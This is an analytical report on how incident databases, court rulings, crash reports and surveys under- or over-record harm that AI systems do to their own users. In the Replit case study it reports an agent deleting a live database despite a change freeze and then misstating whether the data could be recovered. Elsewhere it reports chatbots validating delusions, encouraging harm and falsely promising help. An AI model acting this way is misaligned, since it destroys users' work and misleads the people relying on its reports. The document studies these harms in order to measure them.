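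The comparison has two main weaknesses. New Zealand law requires people to report a collision with a motor vehicle on a public road if it injures someone, but this duty does not cover a cyclist who falls alone. The collisions were also more serious, with 7% leading to a hospital admission, compared with 3% of the other crashes. The difference in severity is unlikely to produce a fortyfold gap by itself, but the legal duty could account for much of it.

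The gap was much smaller for insurance claims in the same survey. Cyclists made claims to New Zealand's public insurer, which covers injuries no matter who is at fault, for 35% of collisions and 28% of other crashes. This suggests that people do report harm in which nobody else was involved if they get something for it and fault doesn't matter.

AI incident databases don't pay victims, and no law requires users to report to them. The lack of payment makes them more like the police than the insurer, which is a reason to expect that they record harm to users less often than harm to third parties. The size of that gap could be very different from forty.

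### A calculation with invented rates

Small differences at each stage can produce a large difference overall, because the pass rates multiply. The table follows 1,000 self-inflicted harms and 1,000 third-party harms through the six stages. All the rates are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Pass rate, users | User harms left | Pass rate, third parties | Third-party harms left |
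|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 200 | 0.7 | 560 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 100 | 0.7 | 392 |
| Disclosure | 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 156.8 |
| Capture | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Scope | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 42.3 |

Users suffered half of the harm, but harm to users accounts for 5% of recorded cases (2.4 of 44.7). Third-party harms are four times as likely to get through disclosure, the stage with the largest difference, and about 18 times as likely to get through all six stages. If the two groups differed only at disclosure, harm to users would account for 20% of recorded cases.

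The general formula needs only three numbers. Let *p* now stand for the true share of harms that fall on users, *a* for the inclusion probability of a user harm and *b* for that of a third-party harm. Then:

recorded share = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In the example, *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.0024 and *b* is about 0.0423. For a given *p*, the recorded share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, not on the overall level of reporting. If both probabilities were ten times higher, the database would hold ten times as many cases and users would still make up 5% of them.

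The formula also works backwards. If *r* is the recorded share, then:

true share = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Richards and colleagues found users among the victims in 35% of AIID incidents. Suppose, as a simplification, that those were all self-inflicted harms and the rest were all third-party harms. If self-inflicted harms were half as likely to be recorded as third-party harms, their true share would be 52%. With the invented rates in the table, it would be 90%. If they were twice as likely to be recorded, it would be 21%.

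### When users are overrepresented

The recorded share is higher than the true share whenever *a* is greater than *b*. This may well be the case for deaths that follow long conversations with a chatbot. Relatives may find the transcript, which shows which product was used and what it wrote, and they have strong reasons to speak to a lawyer or a journalist. That would remove most of the obstacles that keep an ordinary user's harm from becoming public.

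Suppose, again using invented rates, that one in five such deaths enters a database, compared with one in fifty cases in which screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant. If the two were equally common, the deaths would make up 91% of the entries. Anyone who relied on the record would conclude that AI mostly harms its own users.

Duplicates can increase this effect. The OECD's software groups news articles within a four-day window, so it can count a story that returns to the news weeks later as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which US chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, only three individual cases were left.

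But the same search also illustrates undercounting, since they estimated from company data that there were millions of such conversations. Most of those presumably did not end in a death or an injury. A database can therefore count the most dramatic harms to users several times over while missing nearly all the milder ones.

### Trends over time

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods. If a database always records one in 400 user harms, twice as many entries mean twice as many harms. Trends are therefore more reliable than totals, as long as the share of harms recorded stays the same.

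A rise in recorded user harms may not mean that more users are being harmed. In the worked example, raising the users' disclosure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the recorded user harms from 2.4 to 4.8, even if the number of injuries stayed the same. A few prominent lawsuits could raise the disclosure rate by showing other users that their experience has a name and that journalists want to hear about it. Atherton told Booth that the recent rise in AI incidents partly reflects closer media attention.

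Press attention can also fade as AI failures become familiar. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing effects on the AIID. Public interest in AI produces more reports, but individual incidents get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. They suspect that this growing under-reporting is the much stronger effect. Between 2023 and 2025, AIID incidents roughly doubled while companies' spending on access to leading AI models grew 25-fold. Safer systems could explain why incidents grew so much more slowly than use, but so could journalists no longer treating AI mistakes as news.

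The recorded total can give a misleading trend even if every inclusion probability is constant. Suppose that user harms in the worked example double from 1,000 to 2,000 while third-party harms stay at 1,000. The true total rises by 50%, but the recorded total rises from 44.7 to 47.1, or about 5%. The recorded percentage change for each kind of harm is still accurate, because its inclusion probability hasn't changed.

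Elvik calculated the same effect for traffic in Oslo. In 2014 the police recorded 7.5% of the cyclists injured in traffic there and almost no crashes involving a single bicycle. They recorded about half of injuries to people in cars. Elvik then estimated what would happen if a tenth of car travel moved to walking, cycling and public transport. In one scenario, actual injuries rose by 11.5% and recorded injuries by 2.9%. In another, actual injuries rose while recorded injuries fell slightly. AI incident records could similarly understate a rise in harm if people's use of chatbots grows faster than their use of systems whose failures are more visible.

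### Severity

The average inclusion probability for users combines mild and severe harms, which differ greatly in how likely they are to be recorded. In the worked example, the average was 0.0024, or 2.4 cases in 1,000. That average could come from 990 minor harms, each with a one in 2,500 chance of entering the database, and ten severe harms, each with a one in five chance. The database would then hold about five severe cases for every minor one. Severe cases would make up 83% of the recorded user harms but only 1% of all user harms.

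Drug safety data partly support this pattern. In five general-practice studies, Hazell and Shakir found that the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five hospital studies, the median rate for serious side effects was still 95%.

Whether the person died seems to make more of a difference. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British side-effect reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. There were generally fewer reports than hospital cases, but the shortfall appeared smaller for fatal reactions. For at least one type, there were 168 reports of fatal reactions for every 100 in the hospital data.

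If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a reader of the databases would underestimate how often self-inflicted harm happens and overestimate how bad it usually is. Multiplying the recorded cases by a correction factor would not fix this, because it would turn a handful of recorded deaths into hundreds that never happened and still leave out most of the burns and lost files.

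## Cases that became public and what made them public

Some self-inflicted harms have left a detailed public record. A man poisoned himself after consulting a chatbot, and his doctors reported it. A coding agent deleted its user's database, and the user made it public. Judges recorded the invented cases that people filed in more than two thousand court matters, and manufacturers reported crashes in which drivers died with driver assistance switched on. The doctors and the database's owner could have kept quiet, and we would probably never have heard about the poisoning or the deletion. Judges and manufacturers mostly have to record what happened, and their records cover thousands of incidents.

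### A poisoning that doctors published

The published account of the bromide case covers the man's illness in detail but includes little about what ChatGPT contributed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first told staff he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

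The main clue was a blood test that showed a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal maximum of 108, with normal sodium. Standard chloride tests can register bromide as chloride. After ruling out other explanations and talking to poison-control specialists, the doctors concluded that bromide was the most likely cause. A dedicated test measured his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

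As he recovered, the man said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The patient's doctors did not have his chat log, so it is unclear what ChatGPT told him. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, but they thought the answer probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

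Their test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not that the man got the same one, because answers vary and depend on the earlier conversation. He might also have found sodium bromide some other way, since the plan to cut out chloride seems to have been his own. OpenAI did not clear this up. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms, which state that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

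The case probably became public only because the poison caused an odd blood test result, the doctors followed it up, the man recovered enough to mention ChatGPT, and the doctors thought the case worth publishing. If he hadn't mentioned ChatGPT, this would have been one more case of bromide poisoning, which doctors had already traced to supplements and sedatives in other patients. Sometimes they find no source. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* describes one such patient, an 82-year-old man who had hallucinations and several falls.

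Medical journals also favour unusual cases. A patient who stops taking blood-pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice and has a stroke looks like many other stroke patients, so a doctor has little reason to write up the case even if the patient mentions the chatbot.

Psychiatrists who do publish cases find it harder to establish the cause. A laboratory could confirm what had made the man in the bromide case ill, but no test can confirm that a conversation caused an illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a person who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They note that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones getting worse.

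### A deleted database and a victim with an audience

In July 2025, a Replit agent reportedly deleted Jason Lemkin's live database despite a freeze on changes. Lemkin had delegated work to the agent instead of asking it for advice. The case became public because he posted about the deletion on X, where he had been describing the project and where many people in the software business follow him.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and that the company was separating test databases from live ones. Newspapers then reported the story.

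The cause is clearer than in the bromide case because the agent ran the damaging command itself, whereas a person has to decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice. Masad's reply confirmed the central fact, so we don't have to rely on Lemkin's word alone. The agent's statements are much weaker evidence, since it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Without Lemkin's audience, probably only he and Replit would have known about the deletion. A programmer with few followers who loses a week's work to an agent might restore a backup, complain to the company's support desk or start again, none of which leaves a public record.

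Cases that become public this way will tend to involve well-connected users and failures that look like disobedience or deceit. An agent that ignores a freeze, deletes a live database and produces fake data interests even people who have never written a program, while one that overwrites a file with an older version does not, although that failure could be far more common.

### Invented citations and judges who must rule

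A court filing goes to people who have a reason to check it. The opponent gains from finding a mistake, and the judge has to decide whether the arguments are sound. An invented citation is therefore much easier to discover than most errors a user takes from a chatbot.

Typically, a person asks an AI tool to find precedents or draft an argument, the tool supplies cases that do not exist, and the person files them without looking them up. When the opponent or the judge cannot find the cases, the court asks for an explanation and describes the episode in a ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court ordered the lawyers to pay $5,000 after finding that they had acted in bad faith, based partly on their misleading statements to the court.

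Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these rulings in his AI Hallucination Cases database. He began in April 2025 and had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The two databases use different rules, but the AI Incident Database covers harms of every kind, and its incident numbers had passed only 1,780 in October.

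Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The split seems stable, as an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that listed 803 self-represented litigants among 1,345 incidents (60%) in April 2026.

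Most of these cases are therefore clear examples of self-inflicted harm. These litigants are also poorly placed to notice the error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites rulings in which courts noted that such litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's data for Stanford Law School. She argued that most people in the US cannot afford a lawyer and so, unsurprisingly, turn to free or cheap AI tools. She called it a scandal that the tools had damaged so many of their cases.

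Many rulings contain only a warning or an order to explain, so the number of entries is not the number of people penalised. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment of more than one dollar. The median payment was $3,000. Fines for people without lawyers seem rarer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that at least 24 such people in the US had received one by March 2026. Courts can penalise them in other ways too. The AI Incident Database's *Pro se litigants* page includes a person in Arizona who reportedly received sanctions over false citations in a probate appeal.

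Damage to the litigant's own case may matter more than a fine, but it is harder to measure. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used about 2.8 million federal civil filings to study the rise in self-representation since generative AI became widely available. In the civil rights and other statutory cases it examined closely, complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to be dismissed, and there was no evidence that they won more often. AI may not have caused the dismissals, because these complaints came more often from first-time filers, and people with weak claims may be especially likely to write their own complaint with a chatbot.

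#### What a ruling leaves out

Charlotin includes a document if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and, with some exceptions, finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. He does not try to track every false citation. He won't learn of the error if neither the opponent nor the judge looks up the case, or if the parties settle before anyone does.

The rulings also often don't identify which product was responsible. Vaquill found that the tool was "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries (79%). For example, Charlotin's entry on a British tribunal case from November 2025 lists one invented case, four misrepresented ones and a referral to the lawyer's professional regulator, but gives the tool only as "Implied". In the bromide case, by contrast, the doctors knew the product but not what it had written.

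Some legal errors hurt the user without giving anyone a reason to expose them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. An opponent who spots an invented case will tell the judge but will accept a needless concession, and the litigant may never learn that it was a mistake.

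Robert reports that the database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But if newer models make poor arguments instead of inventing cases, the count could fall faster than the harm to litigants.

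Part of the fall may also disappear as older rulings are added. The total rose by 150 between 12 October and 23 November, but the fourth quarter had only 117 cases by then, so at least 33 of the additions must have been rulings from before October.

The evidence that models have improved is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models have since appeared, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026.

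We also can't turn his total into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, though the number is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI use. If those counties are typical, a few hundred rulings per quarter could come from a very small share of AI-assisted filings.

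### Driver assistance and the duty to report

A driver who switches on driver assistance delegates part of the driving. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software for private owners are both Level 2 systems.

After a serious crash, the driver may be dead or may not say that the driver-assistance system was on. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, therefore ordered named companies, not car owners, to report certain crashes. NHTSA says on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that its earlier sources of crash notifications were limited and inconsistent.

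Under the current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had at least one of these results:

- somebody died;
- somebody went to hospital for treatment;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

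The company has five days to report after it receives notice. Complaints, lawsuits and media reports all count as notice, even if the company has not verified them. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June of that year, narrowed the reporting duty for Level 2 systems. Previously, manufacturers also had to report a crash if a vehicle needed towing, as CarExpert noted in its account of the first data in 2022. That trigger now applies only to more highly automated vehicles. If a driver's Level 2 car slides into a ditch, but no airbag deploys and no one goes to hospital, the manufacturer no longer has to report the self-inflicted harm.

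The remaining triggers are also harder to meet for the car's occupants than for people outside it. If the car knocks over a cyclist who only scrapes a knee, the company must report the crash. If the driver gets a sore neck and goes home to rest, the company doesn't have to report it unless an airbag deployed or someone else's injury qualifies. So the order makes serious harm to drivers much more visible, but its record of minor harm is skewed towards people outside the car.

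#### What the reports show about occupants

The public data rarely show whether the injured person was inside the car. A death or hospital visit triggers a report regardless of where the victim was, and the form records the highest severity alleged. In the first 392 Level 2 crashes, CarExpert counted six deaths, five serious injuries, 22 moderate ones and 19 minor ones, without separating occupants from others.

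The written narrative in a crash report would often show what happened, but companies may ask to keep it confidential. *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026), from the car news site Electrek, reports that Tesla accounted for 3,763 crashes, about 85% of the industry's Level 2 total, and had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. The severity field was mostly marked "Unknown". Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of their narratives.

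Electrek has tried to match Tesla's reports to local news about fatal crashes by place, time and vehicle. By 15 October 2026, its *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* listed nine matches. In six, the person who died was in the Tesla, and in three the victim was a motorcyclist or in another vehicle. At least one of the six was a passenger, whose death is a third-party harm in the sense used here.

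Six out of nine can't be used to estimate the true share, because Electrek could match only crashes that the press had covered in enough detail. The list is more useful for showing how such cases become public. The press covered all nine crashes without mentioning driver assistance. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane, killing a 43-year-old man, and state troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Tesla's report to NHTSA listed its driver-assistance system as engaged. Anyone compiling an incident database from news would have had no reason to include the crash until somebody matched the coverage to Tesla's report.

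Even then, the cause is unclear. The order counts a system as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the last 30 seconds, or even if an attempt to switch it on failed. The Florida report does not show whether the system or the driver stopped the car, or what either was responding to.

#### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company can report only the crashes it learns about. Only some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Of the reports on the first 392 crashes, 258 drew on data from the vehicle, 139 on complaints or claims, and a few on other sources. So for roughly a third of the crashes, the duty to report depended largely on somebody contacting the company.

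A company can take weeks to learn of even a fatal crash involving its system. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, contacted it. Ford collected vehicle data to evaluate its system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to identify crashes too. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* page also says that inconsistent data recording limits what can be learned from the Level 2 database.

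These differences make it unreliable to rank manufacturers by the number of reports they file. Tesla's high total partly reflects how much data its cars send back, and probably also how many miles people drive with its systems on. Companies do not have to give NHTSA their mileage. Electrek counted 826 Tesla crashes in the first half of 2026, up 73% from the same period of 2025, but acknowledged that the rate per mile could have fallen.

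### Choosing to record and having to record

Each route has its own first step, and a harm that fails there leaves no public record.

| Who made the record | Could they have kept quiet? | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned man's doctors | Yes | They had to identify the bromide, and the man had to mention ChatGPT |
| Jason Lemkin | Yes | He had to notice the deletion and have people to tell |
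| Judges | Rarely, once somebody challenged a citation | The opponent or the court had to look the citation up |
| Car manufacturers | Not lawfully | The company had to learn of the crash and that the system had been on |

Both the duty to record and differences in how often these harms occur may explain why there are thousands of rulings and crash reports but one published poisoning. Invented citations, for example, could be more common than poisonings.

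Electrek's nine crashes are better evidence because we can compare a voluntary record of each crash with a mandatory one. The reporters did not mention driver assistance, presumably because nobody had told them about it, while Tesla had to report it. Electrek selected crashes that fitted this pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, but they do show that a user's death can receive public attention while the AI system's role stays hidden.

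The legal cases also show that whether an error becomes public can depend on who receives it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help and sends her landlord a letter citing a housing law that the chatbot invented. If the landlord ignores the letter, she may lose her deposit and nobody will record why. If she cites the same law in a court filing, the court has to respond in writing, and the judge may describe the mistake in a public ruling.

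Someone other than the user can also have a financial reason to make a case public. Bloomberg Government reports that an insurer sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. If the allegation is true, the woman's case suffered because she relied on ChatGPT, but the insurer brought the lawsuit. Lawsuits over chatbot-related suicides likewise depend on bereaved families deciding to sue. Lawmakers have also begun to write AI-specific reporting duties, which could make more cases public without a lawsuit.

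Mandatory records can leave out the harm to the user. Judges write about a party's conduct towards the court, so their rulings may describe a false citation at length and barely mention how it harmed the litigant. Tesla has to report a death but can ask to keep the explanation confidential. The doctors did not have to publish anything, but their report contains the fullest account of what happened to the person who relied on the system.

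### What one case can establish

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. The Replit deletion showed that an agent with access to live data could destroy it despite written instructions, so those instructions were not a reliable safeguard. Replit could see that it should keep test and live databases apart without knowing how often such deletions happened.

To prove that a system caused a particular harm, we need to know what the system did, whether the user relied on it, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. The evidence for the Replit case is fairly good on all three points. In the bromide case, the man's own account is evidence that he relied on ChatGPT, but his doctors could not see its answer or know what he would have done without it. Anyone can check a court filing for invented citations, but a litigant who files one might have lost with real citations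 too. A crash report establishes that driver assistance was engaged, but not that it caused the crash.

More cases of the same kind do not remove these doubts. If 3,763 crash reports all omit why the car crashed, another thousand like them will not explain it. More reports do help with comparisons, such as between two versions of a system, if the reports identify the version and the distance each has driven is known. Tesla redacts the software version and does not publish verified mileage.

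A single case shows even less about frequency. If doctors published one in every hundred poisonings that follow a chatbot's advice (an invented rate), one published case would suggest about a hundred poisonings. But chance could easily have produced no reports or several. A standard 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, and dividing by the publication rate gives about 3 to 560 poisonings. At a rate of one in a thousand, the range is about 25 to 5,600. The bromide report doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, or how many people asked a chatbot about their diet and came to no harm.

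## What users report in collected accounts and surveys

Published cases show what can happen to someone who relies on an AI system, but not how often it happens. Users and their relatives have also volunteered accounts to a support group, a regulator and online forums, and pollsters have asked thousands of other people about harm from AI. The volunteered accounts are detailed but come only from people who chose to speak. Surveys reach people who would never have come forward, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

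### Accounts sent to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and submissions with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners.

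Two raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the totals include only features marked present. The raters agreed only moderately on whether a person had delusions (a score of 0.52 out of 1), possibly because many of the accounts were short.

The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), most often a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, the raters recorded validation in 59, encouragement of harm in 21 and a challenge to the person's beliefs in only three. Chatbots may have pushed back more often than that, since people could have left it out of their accounts. Of the 95 users, 28 wrote that the chatbot had claimed to be conscious.

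The most common outcome was isolation (105 accounts), followed by relationship breakdown (61), hospital admission (39) and job loss (31). Four accounts from relatives and others described a death by suicide.

Morrin and colleagues state that their study does not estimate how common such harm is or establish whether chatbots caused it. Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot was involved, and the researchers could not verify any diagnosis. Of the 95 users, 52 reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so some of them might have become ill anyway.

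The differences between users' and relatives' accounts help show what each group can report. Isolation appears in 84% of the accounts from relatives and others but only 31% of those from users. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, appears in 60% and 22% respectively. But 20 users reported that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with one of the other informants. These differences may arise because relatives see the person change while only the user sees the conversation.

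Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lose insight during a delusional episode may be less able to recognise or report it. If so, some of the worst-affected users will be missing from any collection of first-hand accounts. Relatives may also write mainly about the most severe cases. Part of the gap could also come from the questions, because the relatives' form included a direct question about isolation and a checklist of harms.

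Chat logs can show what relatives don't see and users misremember. The doctors in the bromide case lacked this kind of evidence. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project on chatbots used for emotional support, analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm and ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots. The researchers concluded that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking and readily make grandiose claims about users. But these 19 people had also come forward, so their logs can't show how often such conversations happen.

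### Complaints to the US consumer regulator

The complaints about ChatGPT that Gizmodo obtained from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cover a wider range of harm. One person followed ChatGPT's instructions for feeding a puppy, and the dog fell ill. A user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure wrote that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely promised that it had saved their writing and that human staff were coming to help. The user reported losing hours of work while their blood pressure spiked. A user in Virginia went without sleep for more than 24 hours, fearing assassination, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed that its stories about murder plots were real. Gizmodo could not verify any of these accounts because the FTC removed personal details.

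FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against major AI companies in Consumer Sentinel, the database the FTC shares with law enforcement. Many have little to do with harm from relying on AI. One subscriber paid $100 a month for Anthropic's Claude and could barely start a chat, and some people complained about cryptocurrency services they had confused with Elon Musk's xAI.

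Other complaints describe harm that involved no bad advice. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one user reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and wrote that their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. The user's distress came from losing a chatbot they had come to depend on, so an editor looking for a faulty answer would not find one.

The two sets of complaints may overlap, so adding them together could count some complaints twice. FedScoop could not verify its set either. The FTC does not respond to every complaint but uses them to decide where to investigate. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency has since opened an investigation, though the complaints may not be the reason.

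### Chatbot problems on Reddit

People who would never write to a regulator may still complain on a forum. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, searched 51 Reddit communities for discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model identified each risk users mentioned and assigned it to one of seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its category matched the researchers' in 87% of a test sample of 200 entries.

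Most of the risks people mentioned were reliability problems, such as wrong facts and inconsistent answers. The category "Safe", which covers danger to life, health, property or the environment, accounted for 6.39% of the risks mentioned, which is different from 6.39% of chatbot users. If that percentage applies to the dataset's roughly 32,300 links between chatbots and risks, it comes to about 2,060 mentions.

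Those roughly 2,060 mentions include cases in which nobody was injured. In one, ChatGPT suggested that a programmer switch off a browser security feature across a whole website, but the programmer recognised the danger. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, bad advice that nobody acts on is normally not an incident. Another user praised a model for writing gore, which the researchers counted as a capacity for unsafe content. Harm can also be recorded under other categories. A person with cancer was hurt when ChatGPT hinted that a better diet might have prevented the illness, and the researchers classed this as a fairness problem. A false answer that cost someone money could appear under reliability.

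*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which built a list of AI harms from 18 months of Reddit posts, has a similar mixture. Its researchers tried to catch as many possible harms as they could, even if that meant including irrelevant posts, and many of the posts turned out to be routine complaints about usability. Others described severe psychological, reputational or bodily harm. Some posts concerned third-party harm, because they came from job applicants whom employers had assessed with AI interview software. Reddit posts can therefore reveal kinds of harm that nobody has listed yet, but they are a poor basis for counting them.

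### The six people behind a 10% figure

*Ask ChatGPT*, a review of the risks to individual users (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), cites a survey in which 10% of users reported that following ChatGPT's guidance "actually caused harm to them". The review does not give the survey's sample size.

In March 2025, Express Legal Funding, a company that finances people with injury claims, surveyed 100 US adults through SurveyMonkey. Winston (2025), who works for the company, reports the results in *How People Use & Trust ChatGPT in 2025*. Sixty respondents had followed advice or used information from ChatGPT. Asked about the outcome, six of the 60 (10%) chose "Harmful – It caused problems or a bad result", and 42 chose "Helpful".

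Even if those 60 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. Winston also suggests that women may be more critical of the advice than men, but the comparison is between about four women and two men. The wording has also shifted, and "problems or a bad result" could mean a disappointing purchase or a loss to someone other than the user, neither of which is necessarily harm to the person who answered. The survey shows that some people blame ChatGPT for a bad outcome, as the published cases already did.

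### Larger surveys

A larger sample reduces random error but does not fix an unclear question. The Canadian Medical Association commissioned an online survey of 5,000 Canadians in November 2025. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reports that Canadians who acted on AI health advice were five times as likely to experience harms as those who did not.

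News outlets describe the finding differently. Global News reported that people who followed AI advice were five times more likely to report an adverse reaction or negative health effect from it. CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene* (2026) quotes the CMA's president, Margot Burnell, as saying that people who follow advice from online sources have a five-times increased risk of "reporting self-harm". "Self-harm" normally means deliberate injury, and "online sources" covers much more than AI.

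The ratio doesn't show how common the harm was. "Five times as likely" could mean 5% compared with 1%, or 50% compared with 10%. It also can't show that the advice caused the harm, because seriously ill people have more reason to consult a chatbot and are more likely to get worse whatever they do. Ritchie (2026) adds that the survey cannot have a margin of error, because its online sample was not truly random.

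In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, 32% of US adults, or more than 80 million people, said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. The poll did not measure harm, but if the advice harmed a hypothetical one in a thousand of them, there would be more than 80,000 cases a year.

The largest survey covering AI use at work is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Desmarais, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% had made mistakes in their work because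 of AI. Only 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, so these percentages are presumably shares of that group.

The survey is good evidence that people often fail to check AI output, which makes overreliance likely. It is weaker evidence of self-inflicted harm, because an employee might catch the mistake before anyone suffers, or the mistake might harm the employer or a customer instead. The survey also found that almost half of employees had used AI in ways that broke company policy, so many probably have a motive to hide AI mistakes at work.

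Some people report both harm and benefit. Fortune (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people by the personal-finance company Intuit Credit Karma. Over half of those who had asked AI for financial advice said they had made a "poor financial decision or mistake" because of it. Two-thirds had followed the advice, and 80% of these said it had helped their finances. If only people who followed the advice could make a mistake because of it, then at least 75% of them made one, and at least 55% both made a mistake and said the advice helped. Someone might, for example, have lost $50 on a bad share tip but saved $500 by paying off a credit card first. Counting everyone who ever suffered a loss can therefore overstate how many users AI left worse off.

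### Five million people and 1,780 incident numbers

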